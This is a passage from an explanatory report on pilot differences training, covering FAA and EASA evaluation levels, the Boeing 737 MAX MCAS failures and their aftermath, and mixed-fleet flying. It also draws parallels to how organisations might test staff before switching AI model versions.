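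Some of those entries show how much Level A can depend on a good checklist. The new aircraft has switches that let pilots silence certain stall and overspeed warnings. A pilot who forgot about them might have to fly with a false warning sounding, unless the checklist directed them to the right switch. The reasoning behind Level A is easier to accept with such a checklist, because the pilot doesn't have to rely on memory.

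The FAA lists the experience of the eight pilots in the evaluation.

| Pilots from | Captains' hours | First officers' hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States, excluding the FAA | 5,500 | 4,427 |
| Canada | 21,578 | 2,600 |
| Ireland | 11,515 | 2,900 |
| FAA | 15,500 and 35,000 | n/a |

The pilots' experience varied widely, but even the least experienced had 2,600 hours. A first officer new to airline flying may have far fewer. The list also doesn't show each pilot's experience on the 737 separately. That figure would help readers judge how firmly each pilot had learned the older version.

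A group of eight is good at revealing common problems and poor at revealing rare ones. Suppose a fraction *p* of all pilots would make a particular mistake during the test. If the test pilots are a random sample and their mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

chance of seeing the mistake = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Share of all pilots who would make the mistake | Chance that at least one of eight makes it |
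|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |

With eight pilots, the board would probably miss a mistake that one pilot in twenty would make. Even if all eight perform perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The pilots are not a random sample either, because under the FAA's guidance the manufacturer identifies them from industry and the board decides whether to accept them. The pilots also know evaluators are watching, so they may be more alert than on a routine flight.

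A board learns more by watching eight pilots closely than by recording only whether each one passed. Its members can notice hesitation, ask why a pilot looked at the wrong display, and have the pilot repeat a manoeuvre. The test can also include an engine failure, which a pilot might never meet in service. Small trials are therefore useful for finding out how a mistake happens, even though they can't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

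### Including less experienced pilots

After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to use a wider range of test pilots. *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, an article in *Flying* magazine, reports that the agency had mostly used pilots from US airlines before the MAX was grounded. Those pilots didn't necessarily represent the experience or skill of everyone who would fly the aircraft.

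The new policy, issued on 27 December 2021, calls for pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines. The FAA's current guidance applies this to passenger aircraft with 30 or more seats and to their cargo versions. Neither document sets a minimum number of pilots or specifies how inexperienced any of them should be.

The change is hard to evaluate from the 737's history because the FAA has no records of pilot experience for the versions it evaluated before the 737-10. Readers can't use the report to check whether the pilots in the 2016 MAX tests were unusually experienced.

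A 2024 test of the head-worn display for the Next Generation 737 was better documented. Its three captains had between 20 and 10,299 hours on the 737, and four of the six pilots had never used a head-up display. Experienced pilots can still be new to the aircraft or the equipment. Total hours would not show this difference, just as they did not for the Gulfstream pilots at Houston.

### How the European tests differ

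European evaluators use the same test numbers, but some of the steps after a failed test differ. EASA's *Corrigendum to Decision 2021/012/R* (2023), a set of corrections to its specifications, provides for another T2 and T3 after a failure if the manufacturer wants credit for what the two aircraft still have in common. The FAA also allows a shorter course after a failed T2, but its summary of the tests lists only T5 as the next step.

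The agencies also differ on Level C checks. EASA requires a partial check on a suitable simulation device that a regulator has qualified, while the FAA also accepts interactive computer instruction. A European pilot may therefore have to demonstrate a skill on more realistic equipment than the FAA would require at the same level.

EASA sets difference levels for training, checking and currency. Its master table of differences between variants is binding on airlines and training organisations, but the manufacturer's daily training outline is a recommendation, so an airline can rearrange the course more easily than it can lower the required level.

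### Testing people on a new AI model

For an AI tool, a release note is equivalent to Level A training. A note may be enough for a new button, because users will see the button. It prepares them less well for a new pattern of errors, because a wrong answer can look as polished as a correct one. Forgetting the warning may also cause harm.

The experienced staff who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update before its release were a little like the pilots in T2, since they knew the old model. But OpenAI had not agreed on when their concerns would count as a failure. It also did not describe a test of whether people used to the old model could still recognise bad answers.

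Bansal and colleagues' game comes closer to T1, because players who had learned when to trust the old version of Marvin received no training on the new one. An organisation could use the same design before switching models.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants to know whether its claims staff can work safely with a new model. It could give them past claims with known answers, including extra cases that the model gets wrong. The staff would first review the old model's answers, then the new model's answers to different claims. These results are invented to show how the insurer might interpret such a trial.

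| Staff | Model | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---:|
| Experienced users of the old model | Old | 80% |
| The same people, with no briefing | New | 55% |
| Claims staff who have used neither model | New | 75% |
| A second group of experienced users, after a briefing | New | 78% |

The fall from 80 to 55 per cent could be due to old habits, or the new model's errors might be harder for anyone to spot. Staff who had used neither model caught 75 per cent, which suggests that experience with the old model made the new model's errors harder to spot. The insurer should make sure that the groups are equally good at assessing claims, or the comparison could be misleading.

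The final group serves the purpose of T3. Its members are new to the trial, so their better result is more likely to come from the briefing than from practice with the test. The insurer should then watch a few of them do a normal day's work, since people may check answers less carefully when they are interrupted or have a backlog of claims.

If staff with no experience of either model had also caught only 55 per cent, a briefing on the differences between the models would be less likely to help. The insurer might then need a second reviewer for some claims, or keep the old model as long as it could.

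AI developers could run much larger trials than aviation regulators can, which would help them catch rarer mistakes, but only if they measure those mistakes. A mistake that 1 per cent of people would make has an 8 per cent chance of appearing among eight pilots and a 95 per cent chance of appearing among 300 users.

Not every model release needs such a trial. If a manager reads every letter the model drafts in full before it goes out, the organisation may reasonably decide by analysis that a small change in the drafts is safe. It should have more evidence when users check only the answers that look suspicious, because the new model may change which answers look suspicious.

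## The Boeing 737 MAX and the training that left out MCAS

Tests with pilots can reveal problems only with changes the evaluators know about. The Flight Standardization Board had an outdated description of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight-control software, when it tested the first 737 MAX in 2016. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the differences course. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

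The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Accident investigators and the Justice Department, who made separate inquiries, broadly agree with the committee about what the software did and what pilots were not told, but they disagree more about who was to blame.

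### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the 737-800, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings generate lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tends to raise the nose. Pilots would have felt the control column getting lighter as they approached a stall, but certification rules require the force to keep increasing.

Boeing corrected this with software, MCAS. If a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the MAX handle more like the 737-800, which helped Boeing argue for a short differences course.

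### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. The software activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, the extra weight that people feel in such a turn. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed, so engineers extended MCAS to cover this. They removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall doesn't produce a high g-force. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

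Both changes addressed a real handling problem, but together they made a false sensor reading much more dangerous. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. According to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), this design contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Once the g-force condition was removed, one faulty sensor could activate the software in ordinary flight, soon after take-off.

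Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column. MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. A sensor fault could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, with each push up to four times as large as the original design allowed.

### Boeing's reasons for avoiding simulator training

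Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and an airline that already flew 737s could introduce the MAX more cheaply if its pilots didn't need simulator sessions. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports a House committee's finding that Boeing used this saving to win orders.

Boeing had agreed in a contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, or $150 million across the 150 MAX aircraft that Southwest first ordered. Level B training, which a computer lesson can satisfy, was therefore a commercial target for Boeing years before the board tested any pilots.

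The target affected how Boeing employees talked about MCAS. In 2013, staff recorded a concern that presenting it as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which earlier 737s had. This had some technical basis, since both systems move the stabiliser automatically. But a pilot who knew Speed Trim would not have learned from that description what MCAS could do after a sensor failed.

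### How the board came to set Level B

According to a Justice Department statement of facts that Boeing accepted in 2021, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA in March 2016 to agree to remove MCAS from the manual and the training. He said MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. That fairly described the original design, but Boeing was already expanding it.

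The board tested the course on differences from the 737-800 in July and August 2016, and provisionally set the training at Level B in August. In November, Forkner discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. According to the Justice Department, neither man then corrected what they had told the officials responsible for training.

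Other Boeing employees had disclosed the expansion to the FAA staff who were assessing whether the design met airworthiness standards, but the information had not reached the FAA staff who needed it to set the training. An organisation could make the same mistake if its engineers received a supplier's full technical notes while the staff writing the user guide worked from an earlier summary.

*The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the preliminary findings of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that the FAA approved the 737-8 under an amended type certificate on 8 March 2017. The board's report followed on 5 July and did not mention MCAS. Boeing had left it out first, the FAA did the same, and airlines then omitted it from their own courses.

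The 2016 tests were unlikely to expose the problem. With a working sensor, MCAS would stay inactive in almost all airline flying, and when it did act, it was supposed to make the MAX feel like the older aircraft. The board would have seen the danger only if it had simulated a false angle-of-attack reading, and it had little reason to do so because it understood MCAS to be irrelevant to normal flying.

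At least one customer considered giving its pilots more than the minimum training. In 2017, the Indonesian airline Lion Air raised the possibility of simulator training for its MAX pilots, and Forkner persuaded it that this was unnecessary. Airlines may exceed the minimum, but Lion Air was relying on advice from Boeing, which wanted to establish that the minimum was enough.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics had just replaced, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who used them less, and the aircraft dived.

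A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the previous day. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand, but did not fully describe the fault in the maintenance log. Their flight showed that pilots could recover without knowing about MCAS, although this crew had help from a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit.

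In November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings that could make the nose pitch down. Boeing told pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it should not. Boeing did not name MCAS in the bulletin but described the system in a message to airlines a few days later.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 75 degrees while the right read about 15. After MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew used the cutout switches, as the checklist required. But the aircraft was flying very fast with the engines still at take-off power, and the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew appear to have reconnected the electric trim motor, and MCAS activated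 again.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX that month. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, the committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, as well as inadequate FAA oversight. The committee concluded that the accidents did not come from a "singular failure, technical mistake, or mismanaged event".

### Four seconds or ten

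Engineers rate a failure's severity partly by predicting how pilots will respond. If they expect pilots to stop a runaway system quickly, they may give the failure a lower rating, and the rules then require less protection in the design. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The decision to let MCAS rely on a single sensor therefore depended in part on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly.

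Boeing assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA.

The difference in reaction time matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second. The stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in the first four seconds and reach the 2.5-degree limit in a little over nine. A pilot who took ten seconds to react would face the whole movement and would be pulling much harder on the column by then.

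One test pilot's slow response was a reason to test more pilots, though it did not establish how long most would take. The case for more testing was stronger because a test pilot is likely to know the aircraft better than an airline pilot who has never heard of MCAS.

Later simulator tests also made the task too easy. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement without the sensor fault that would cause it, so pilots in the tests didn't experience the other effects of a false reading. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. A pilot might recognise a runaway stabiliser quickly when nothing else is wrong, but take much longer when there are several alarms for what seem to be different problems.

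### What better information could have changed

The Lion Air pilots had no description of MCAS. They could see the trim wheel turning and could have followed the runaway stabiliser checklist. But many pilots would expect a runaway to continue, and MCAS stopped and restarted. Knowing that the software could restart after five seconds would have helped them interpret what they saw.

Some of the information pilots had was also wrong. The MAX was supposed to alert them when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on most of the aircraft the alert did not work unless the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later software update, but did not tell the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. A pilot relying on the documentation might have taken the absence of an alert as evidence that the sensors agreed.

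Yet better information might not have prevented the second crash. Airlines had received Boeing's bulletin four months earlier, and the Ethiopian crew at first used the switches it recommended. They still had to cope with the alarms, the high speed and a trim wheel they could barely move. If the software had compared the two sensors before activating MCAS, both accidents would probably have been prevented, because one sensor was still working in each case. Training was a weaker protection because it depended on two pilots recognising the fault and responding correctly within seconds.

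### The case for blaming the crews

Some pilots and commentators put more weight on airmanship. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (2019) that competent crews should have recognised a familiar kind of trim failure and switched off the motor. He also criticised training and safety standards at Lion Air and in the wider Indonesian airline industry.

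The accident reports support part of this argument. Indonesian investigators listed weaknesses in the Lion Air crew's manual flying, checklist use and communication among the contributing factors, and noted that instructors had seen similar problems in earlier training. They also criticised the aircraft's maintenance and the incomplete report of the previous day's fault. But the same list of factors includes MCAS's dependence on one sensor, Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots and the absence of MCAS from the manual.

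Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's investigators attributed it to MCAS in their final report of December 2022. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing built the aircraft in the US, agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause. But it argued that the crew could still have recovered with the existing procedures if they had reduced power and made better use of the electric trim before switching it off. French investigators also thought the report included too little about the crew.

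The evidence therefore supports treating crew performance as a cause alongside the design, not instead of it. Boeing had relied on pilots as the protection against a sensor failure, so it needed to know how ordinary crews, including inexperienced ones, would perform. The Ethiopian first officer had 361 total flying hours, far fewer than any pilot in the board's 2026 evaluation of the 737-10.

### How the criminal case ended

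In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that evaluated training. The case ended almost five years later without the company going to trial.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The department agrees to defer prosecution. Boeing accepts the statement of facts and agrees to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines |
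| March 2022 | A jury acquits Forkner of fraud |
| May 2024 | The department says Boeing broke the 2021 agreement by failing to maintain an adequate compliance programme |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | The department agrees not to prosecute if Boeing pays or invests more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families |
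| 6 November 2025 | O'Connor grants the department's request to dismiss the charge |

O'Connor wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest, but that he lacked the authority to refuse it for that reason. Some of the families then asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision.

Forkner's acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove he committed a crime. Boeing had already admitted that the training officials did not have the right information. Forkner's lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed.

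The department and the House committee also drew different conclusions about the company. In the 2021 agreement, prosecutors said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The committee described wider problems. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists them as production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. Both accounts can be largely true, because prosecutors had to identify a crime and the people who committed it, while Congress could criticise incentives that made an honest description of MCAS expensive.

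### The training that pilots received in 2020

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off if they disagreed too much. The new software could activate only once each time the angle of attack became high, and it limited how far the stabiliser moved so that a pilot could still control the aircraft by pulling on the column.

In January 2020 Boeing had also reversed its position on training and recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots. That November the FAA required special training, including the MCAS demonstration. In its revised report, the board also requires ground training on how MCAS works, how it can fail and what alerts pilots will receive.

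Other parts of the new training correspond closely to what went wrong in the two accidents.

| Problem in the accidents | What pilots now practise or learn |
|---|---|
| A sensor fault produced several alarms | Deciding which alert to deal with first when one fault triggers many |
| A false angle-of-attack reading made the airspeed displays unreliable | Handling unreliable airspeed after a false high reading |
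| The Ethiopian crew could not move the trim wheel at high speed | How speed affects the force needed, and different ways of turning the wheel |
| The crew switched off the electric trim with the nose still heavy | Using electric trim to reduce the load on the column before switching it off |

Pilots repeat the exercises on runaway stabilisers, stabiliser trim and unreliable airspeed at least every 36 months. The airspeed training also applies to pilots of the Next Generation 737, which has no MCAS, because investigation of the MAX showed that they needed those skills too.

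### What manufacturers now have to disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires applicants seeking approval of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA safety-critical information, and it limits the FAA's ability to delegate certain certification decisions to the manufacturer. A unit of Boeing employees has long done some certification work on the FAA's behalf.

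The 2025 guidance on Flight Standardization Boards applies the Act to training. The FAA asks manufacturers of large aircraft for details of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed, or operate a safety-critical control, without a command from the crew. The details include what the system is for, how it can fail and how pilots will know. The guidance specifically includes systems an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, a description that fits MCAS closely.

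For aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats, manufacturers should also explain how quickly they expect pilots to respond to a failure, and why. This applies to failures classed as "major" or worse, so it would have covered an MCAS fault as Boeing classified it.

The request for evidence about response times may still leave a gap, because it covers only failures that operational data have not already "proven or studied". Boeing had treated an MCAS fault as a form of runaway stabiliser, which pilots had trained for since the earliest 737s. A manufacturer could make a similar argument about another new system, and the FAA would have to decide whether the old evidence applied.

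The guidance is not legally binding and says that manufacturers "should" provide this information, but for safety-critical information it refers to a binding federal statute. The statute gives the FAA a firmer basis for demanding an answer, but officials still have to recognise when the answer is incomplete. In 2016, the training evaluators didn't know about the expansion of MCAS, although some other FAA staff did, so new disclosure rules will help only if the information reaches the board.

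### Approval of the last two MAX versions

The FAA required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerting system and the engine anti-ice system before approving the MAX-7 in August 2026. It also said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, instead of leaving all of it to Boeing.

The MAX-10 followed in October. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls it the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act. Under the original Act, the FAA could not approve a new airliner without a modern crew alerting system after December 2022. Neither of the remaining MAX versions was ready, and Congress had exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements.

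These include the Enhanced Angle of Attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. They address the confusion that both accident crews faced, though less completely than a new alerting system might have. The MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first approved in the 1960s, kept the 737's older alerting design because the FAA let Boeing use earlier rules for parts of the plane.

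Approval of the MAX-10 started the timetable for adding the improvements to the rest of the MAX fleet. Ryan gives deadlines of October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service, so pilots may fly aircraft with and without the improvements for some time.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that confirm each new MAX is safe to operate. In July 2026, it let Boeing resume, with FAA inspectors continuing to observe the company.

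### Relying on a supplier's description

Regulators depend on manufacturers because nobody else knows a new design as well. But Boeing had a financial interest in having MCAS treated as a small addition to a familiar system. If MCAS was treated as a new system that pilots had to practise with, Boeing would lose its selling point for the MAX and could lose money on every aircraft it sold to Southwest.

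An AI developer may have a milder version of the same interest. Customers are more likely to accept a new model quickly if the developer presents it as a straightforward improvement, and every recommendation to retest or retrain makes the change more expensive for them. A developer can understate a change without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI misjudged the size of its April 2025 update, and Forkner's description of MCAS had been accurate for an earlier version.

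When a developer calls a change "small", the customer can rely less on that word by asking for the facts behind it. If the AI tool can send messages or change files, the customer should ask what the new version may do without being told to, and whether that has changed since the developer wrote its description. If the developer expects users to catch mistakes, the customer should ask how many people the developer tested, how quickly they noticed the mistakes, and whether they were doing anything else at the time.

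The customer should also decide what training it needs before the supplier tells it that none is necessary. In 2017, Lion Air rightly asked whether its pilots needed training, but it let Boeing, which was selling the aircraft, answer the question.

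## Working with several versions at the same time

An airline with both Next Generation and MAX 737s may assign the same pilot to one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Differences training prepares the pilot for the first move to the MAX. After that, the pilot may switch between the two for years and has to be ready for an emergency in either.

### Why alternating is harder than changing once

*Mixed Fleet Flying (MFF)* (Cheung, 2021) gives flare heights of about 40 feet for the Airbus A380 and about 30 feet for the A320. A pilot who moves permanently from the A320 to the A380 can let the old habit fade, and the new height will probably feel natural after a few months of landings. Someone who flies both has to remember both heights and choose the right one each time, so neither can become fully automatic.

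Alternating between versions also divides a pilot's practice. A pilot who flies one version on nine flights in ten may go weeks without using the other version's procedures, long enough for the more familiar habits to replace them. Lyall and Wickens found that more tasks were affected after a longer gap, although the number was small for the pair of aircraft they studied. Regulators therefore limit how long a pilot can go without practice and decide when practice on one aircraft may count for another.

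### Keeping current on each version

In the UK, a pilot who flies two versions must by default meet every requirement for each. The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.140 Operation on more than one type or variant* allows an exception only where the mandatory part of the aircraft's operational suitability data gives credit for training, checks or recent experience.

Under the EU rules published on EUR-Lex, an airline pilot's proficiency check is normally valid for six months, and a line check, which takes place on the aircraft, is valid for twelve. A pilot who flies one aircraft type therefore takes two proficiency checks and one line check a year. A pilot who flies two types would take four proficiency checks and two line checks if checks on one type earned no credit towards the other. In its 2014 guidance, EASA accepted line checks that alternate between two aircraft if the data allows it, so that a check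 on one aircraft also renews the line check for the other.

Take-offs and landings in one aircraft type can also count towards the requirement for another. US airline pilots need at least three of each in a type within the previous 90 days. The FAA can credit those made in a different type of the same make, with its own type certificate, if tests show an equivalent level of safety in the take-off, initial climb, approach and landing. A long-haul pilot who lands only a few times a month could then avoid a trip to the simulator.

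But a pilot may have landed both aircraft last week without touching the system that differs between them. The FAA therefore has separate checks for some of the 737's equipment. If a version has a flight management system, pilots must show they can use it in normal and abnormal conditions, and the FAA wants a hands-on demonstration. Pilots who use a head-up display should periodically show they can fly without it, and an examiner may ask them to do so at any time.

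The FAA is less demanding about the difference between the Next Generation and the MAX. Pilots who have completed the special MAX training can stay current on both with Level B training, such as a computer lesson. The FAA sets no separate minimum number of flights for each. Because both aircraft are the same type, a pilot could apparently meet the 90-day rule by flying only the Next Generation and then fly a MAX.

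### Taking checks in turn

The FAA recommends that pilots who fly more than one group of 737s, such as the Next Generation and the MAX, alternate their proficiency checks between groups. Captains take a check every six months and other pilots every year. The table shows how long each pilot would wait before taking another check on the same group.

| Pilot | Flies one group | Alternates between two | Alternates between three |
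|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Captain | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| First officer | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

A first officer who flies two groups could therefore go two years between full checks on the MAX. For differences within a group, such as those between the 737-700 and the 737-800, the airline may use a questionnaire, an oral review or ground training instead.

FAA officials may not approve this simpler method if it leads to a progressive loss of knowledge or skill. An airline can tell whether it meets this sensible condition only by comparing results on the same topics over several years, because a pilot who forgets a little each time may still pass every check.

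### Limits on the number of types

The EU's current version of ORO.FC.140 sets no limit on how many aircraft types an aeroplane pilot may fly. It requires the airline to put suitable procedures and any restrictions in its operations manual. EASA's 2014 guidance recommended numerical limits, but an airline may depart from such guidance if it can show another way to comply.

The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.240 Operation on more than one type or variant* lists what an airline's procedures must cover, including how much experience a pilot needs on one aircraft before starting to train for another, and how much recent experience the pilot needs on each. EU law also bars most airline pilots who have started a conversion course from flying another type until they finish or abandon the course. This way, the pilot can form new habits without practising the old ones in between.

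The UK CAA's *ORO.CC.250 Operation on more than one aircraft type or variant* limits cabin crew to three aircraft types, or four with the regulator's approval. For the fourth, at least two of the types must have similar safety equipment and similar type-specific emergency procedures, and the general procedures must be identical. These conditions are close to Hawkins's argument that crew need to find equipment in the same place on every aircraft.

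A simple count would work less well for pilots. Learmount and Phelan quoted Hans-Ulrich Raulf of the German Cockpit Association, who thought the 737-100 and 737-700 differed much more than the Airbus A320 and A330. But the two 737s share a US pilot rating and the two Airbuses do not, so a limit based on ratings would restrict the Airbus pair but allow the harder 737 pair.

An airline can also reduce the differences between its aircraft. It can order the Next Generation with the traditional display format, which reduces the training for pilots coming from a Classic. It can also use the same procedures wherever the aircraft allow it, as Lyall and Wickens recommended. Some differences will remain. For example, the FAA requires pilots of mixed 737 fleets to know which aircraft have winglets, since winglets affect ground clearance and the crosswind guidance for take-off and landing.

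### Why airlines mix their fleets

The main benefit is easier rostering. Suppose an airline has two small fleets, each with a 10 per cent chance of needing a standby captain on any day. If each fleet has its own pilots, the airline keeps two captains on standby. If every captain can fly both aircraft, one is enough unless both fleets need a standby captain on the same day. That would happen about 1 per cent of the time if absences are independent (0.1 × 0.1). The airline can also replace an aircraft of one type with the other type at short notice without finding a new crew.

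Cathay Pacific was an early example of mixed-fleet flying. It had 55 complete crews qualified on both the twin-engined A330 and the four-engined A340 by the time Learmount and Phelan published their article, before 1997. Its Airbus fleet manager, Rick Fry, said the arrangement worked well but warned that airlines with different labour relations might find it harder to adopt.

Lufthansa considered combining its A320 and A340 pilots but dropped the plan because each fleet had grown so large that sharing pilots would not have made rostering more flexible. A large fleet already has many pilots who can replace one another.

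All Nippon Airways had the opposite problem, with only three A380s. In 2021 Japan's regulator allowed its pilots to fly the A320 and the A380 in the same period, and Cheung reported that it would be the first airline to combine them. Flying the A320 could give A380 pilots more frequent take-offs and landings, and a wider mix of airports and weather. But the different flare heights limit how much of that practice carries over. A pilot whose judgment improves with variety may also still confuse the two aircraft's procedures.

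Cathay's favourable account came from a manager responsible for the fleet, and Learmount and Phelan gave no error rates to support it. The regulator had to judge All Nippon's plan before the airline had any results, so its approval shows only that it thought the plan acceptable.

### The pilots' case against

According to Cheung, a Norwegian pilots' association argued that mixed-fleet flying does not improve safety. An airline can prove to the regulator that its pilots handle both aircraft competently, but this does not make them safer than pilots who fly only one. The argument is fair if the airline presents mixed-fleet flying as a safety measure. If the aim is to save money, the airline only has to show that the extra risk is acceptably small.

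The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, was also cautious, and pointed out that subtle changes can be the most confusing. British Airways pilots flew the 757 and 767 under a common rating, but the two aircraft had become so different that the airline split their shared technical manual in two, although pilots kept a single flying manual. Raulf observed that someone current on every version of the 737 would own a library of manuals and have to remember every amendment to them.

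He also warned against judging aircraft by their similarities. He said a Boeing 747 with failed hydraulics is radically different to fly from a 777 with degraded electronic flight controls. Pilots may need different skills after a failure even if the two cockpits are much alike when everything works.

Cheung's example of the danger is an ATR 72 crash that killed 49 people. The crew followed incorrect procedures during a missed approach, and investigators recommended better training for pilots moving from the older ATR 72 to the 600 series. This supports good differences training, but it is weaker evidence against mixed fleets because the recommendation concerns the move to the newer version, not the effects of alternating between the two.

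### Going back to an aircraft without the new system

In its draft report on the 737, the FAA found Level A training sufficient for the MAX's Enhanced Angle of Attack system. Pilots have to learn how the system works, what it displays and how the checklists differ between aircraft with and without it. But the FAA did not evaluate moving from an aircraft with the system to one without it.

That might matter little for a pilot who changes aircraft once, since few would move permanently to the older standard. In a mixed fleet, every pilot makes the untested move whenever they are rostered to fly an aircraft of the older standard after one of the newer. Airlines have until October 2029 to fit the system to MAX aircraft already in service, so fleets could stay mixed for three years.

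The special MAX training includes a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off, so these pilots have practised responding without the new system. The board has not tested whether they will still do this promptly after months of flying with the system, when they may have begun to expect its help.

Training may also run in a different direction from the airline's paperwork. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ORO* (2022) explains that a trainee may already know the "other" aircraft and need training on the base aircraft. The FAA report is a draft, so the board could still add an evaluation of the return.

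### The dispute over crew alerting

In autumn 2022, US pilot unions disagreed about whether one fleet should have two kinds of alerting system. Without an exemption from Congress's approaching deadline, Boeing would have had to give the MAX-7 and MAX-10 a modern system or cancel them, while the MAX-8 and MAX-9 would have kept the old one.

| Group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | For an extension | One alerting system across the 737 family is safer |
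| Southwest Airlines Pilots Association | For an extension | Safety and commonality, with modern alerting on future designs |
| Air Line Pilots Association | No public position on an extension | Reportedly told lawmakers in private that a common flight deck was less risky |
| Allied Pilots Association (American Airlines) | Against an extension | Modern alerts would help crews identify failures and decide what to do first |

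Aviación al Día (2022) quoted Casey Murray, president of the Southwest pilots' union, who wanted the remaining 737 MAX versions certified under the same rules as the rest of the family. Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck* attributes the Air Line Pilots Association's private position to unnamed sources, so that position is less certain than the others.

Edward Sicher, president of the American Airlines pilots' union, rejected the claim that moving between the systems would confuse pilots. "Nothing could be further from our flight deck reality," he said in a union statement reported by The Columbian. He wanted Boeing to install modern systems because they would reduce confusion during complex malfunctions. In both MAX accidents, one faulty sensor set off several conflicting alerts.

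*U.S. Pilots Split Over Boeing 737 MAX Crew Alerting Need* (Broderick and Goldstein) described the difficulty as recognising slight variations between nearly identical aircraft. That supports Boeing's argument about small changes, but a new alerting system would be hard to overlook. A pilot would know before take-off which system the aircraft had, and large, visible differences are often less dangerous than small ones. But pilots use an alerting system most in an emergency, when they have the least time to remember how the aircraft they are flying presents a fault.

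Neither side, as these outlets reported their public arguments, cited a trial in which pilots alternated between the two systems. The FAA's T3 test would suit such a trial, since it ends with realistic flights that can be used to examine the effects of mixed-fleet flying. Pilots could have handled the same sensor failure in each version, in both orders, and the board could have compared the time saved by better alerts with any errors caused by switching.

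Congress granted the exemption, so the 737 family kept one basic alerting design. But the improvements Congress required in return have themselves created a mixed fleet.

### Colleagues with different AI models

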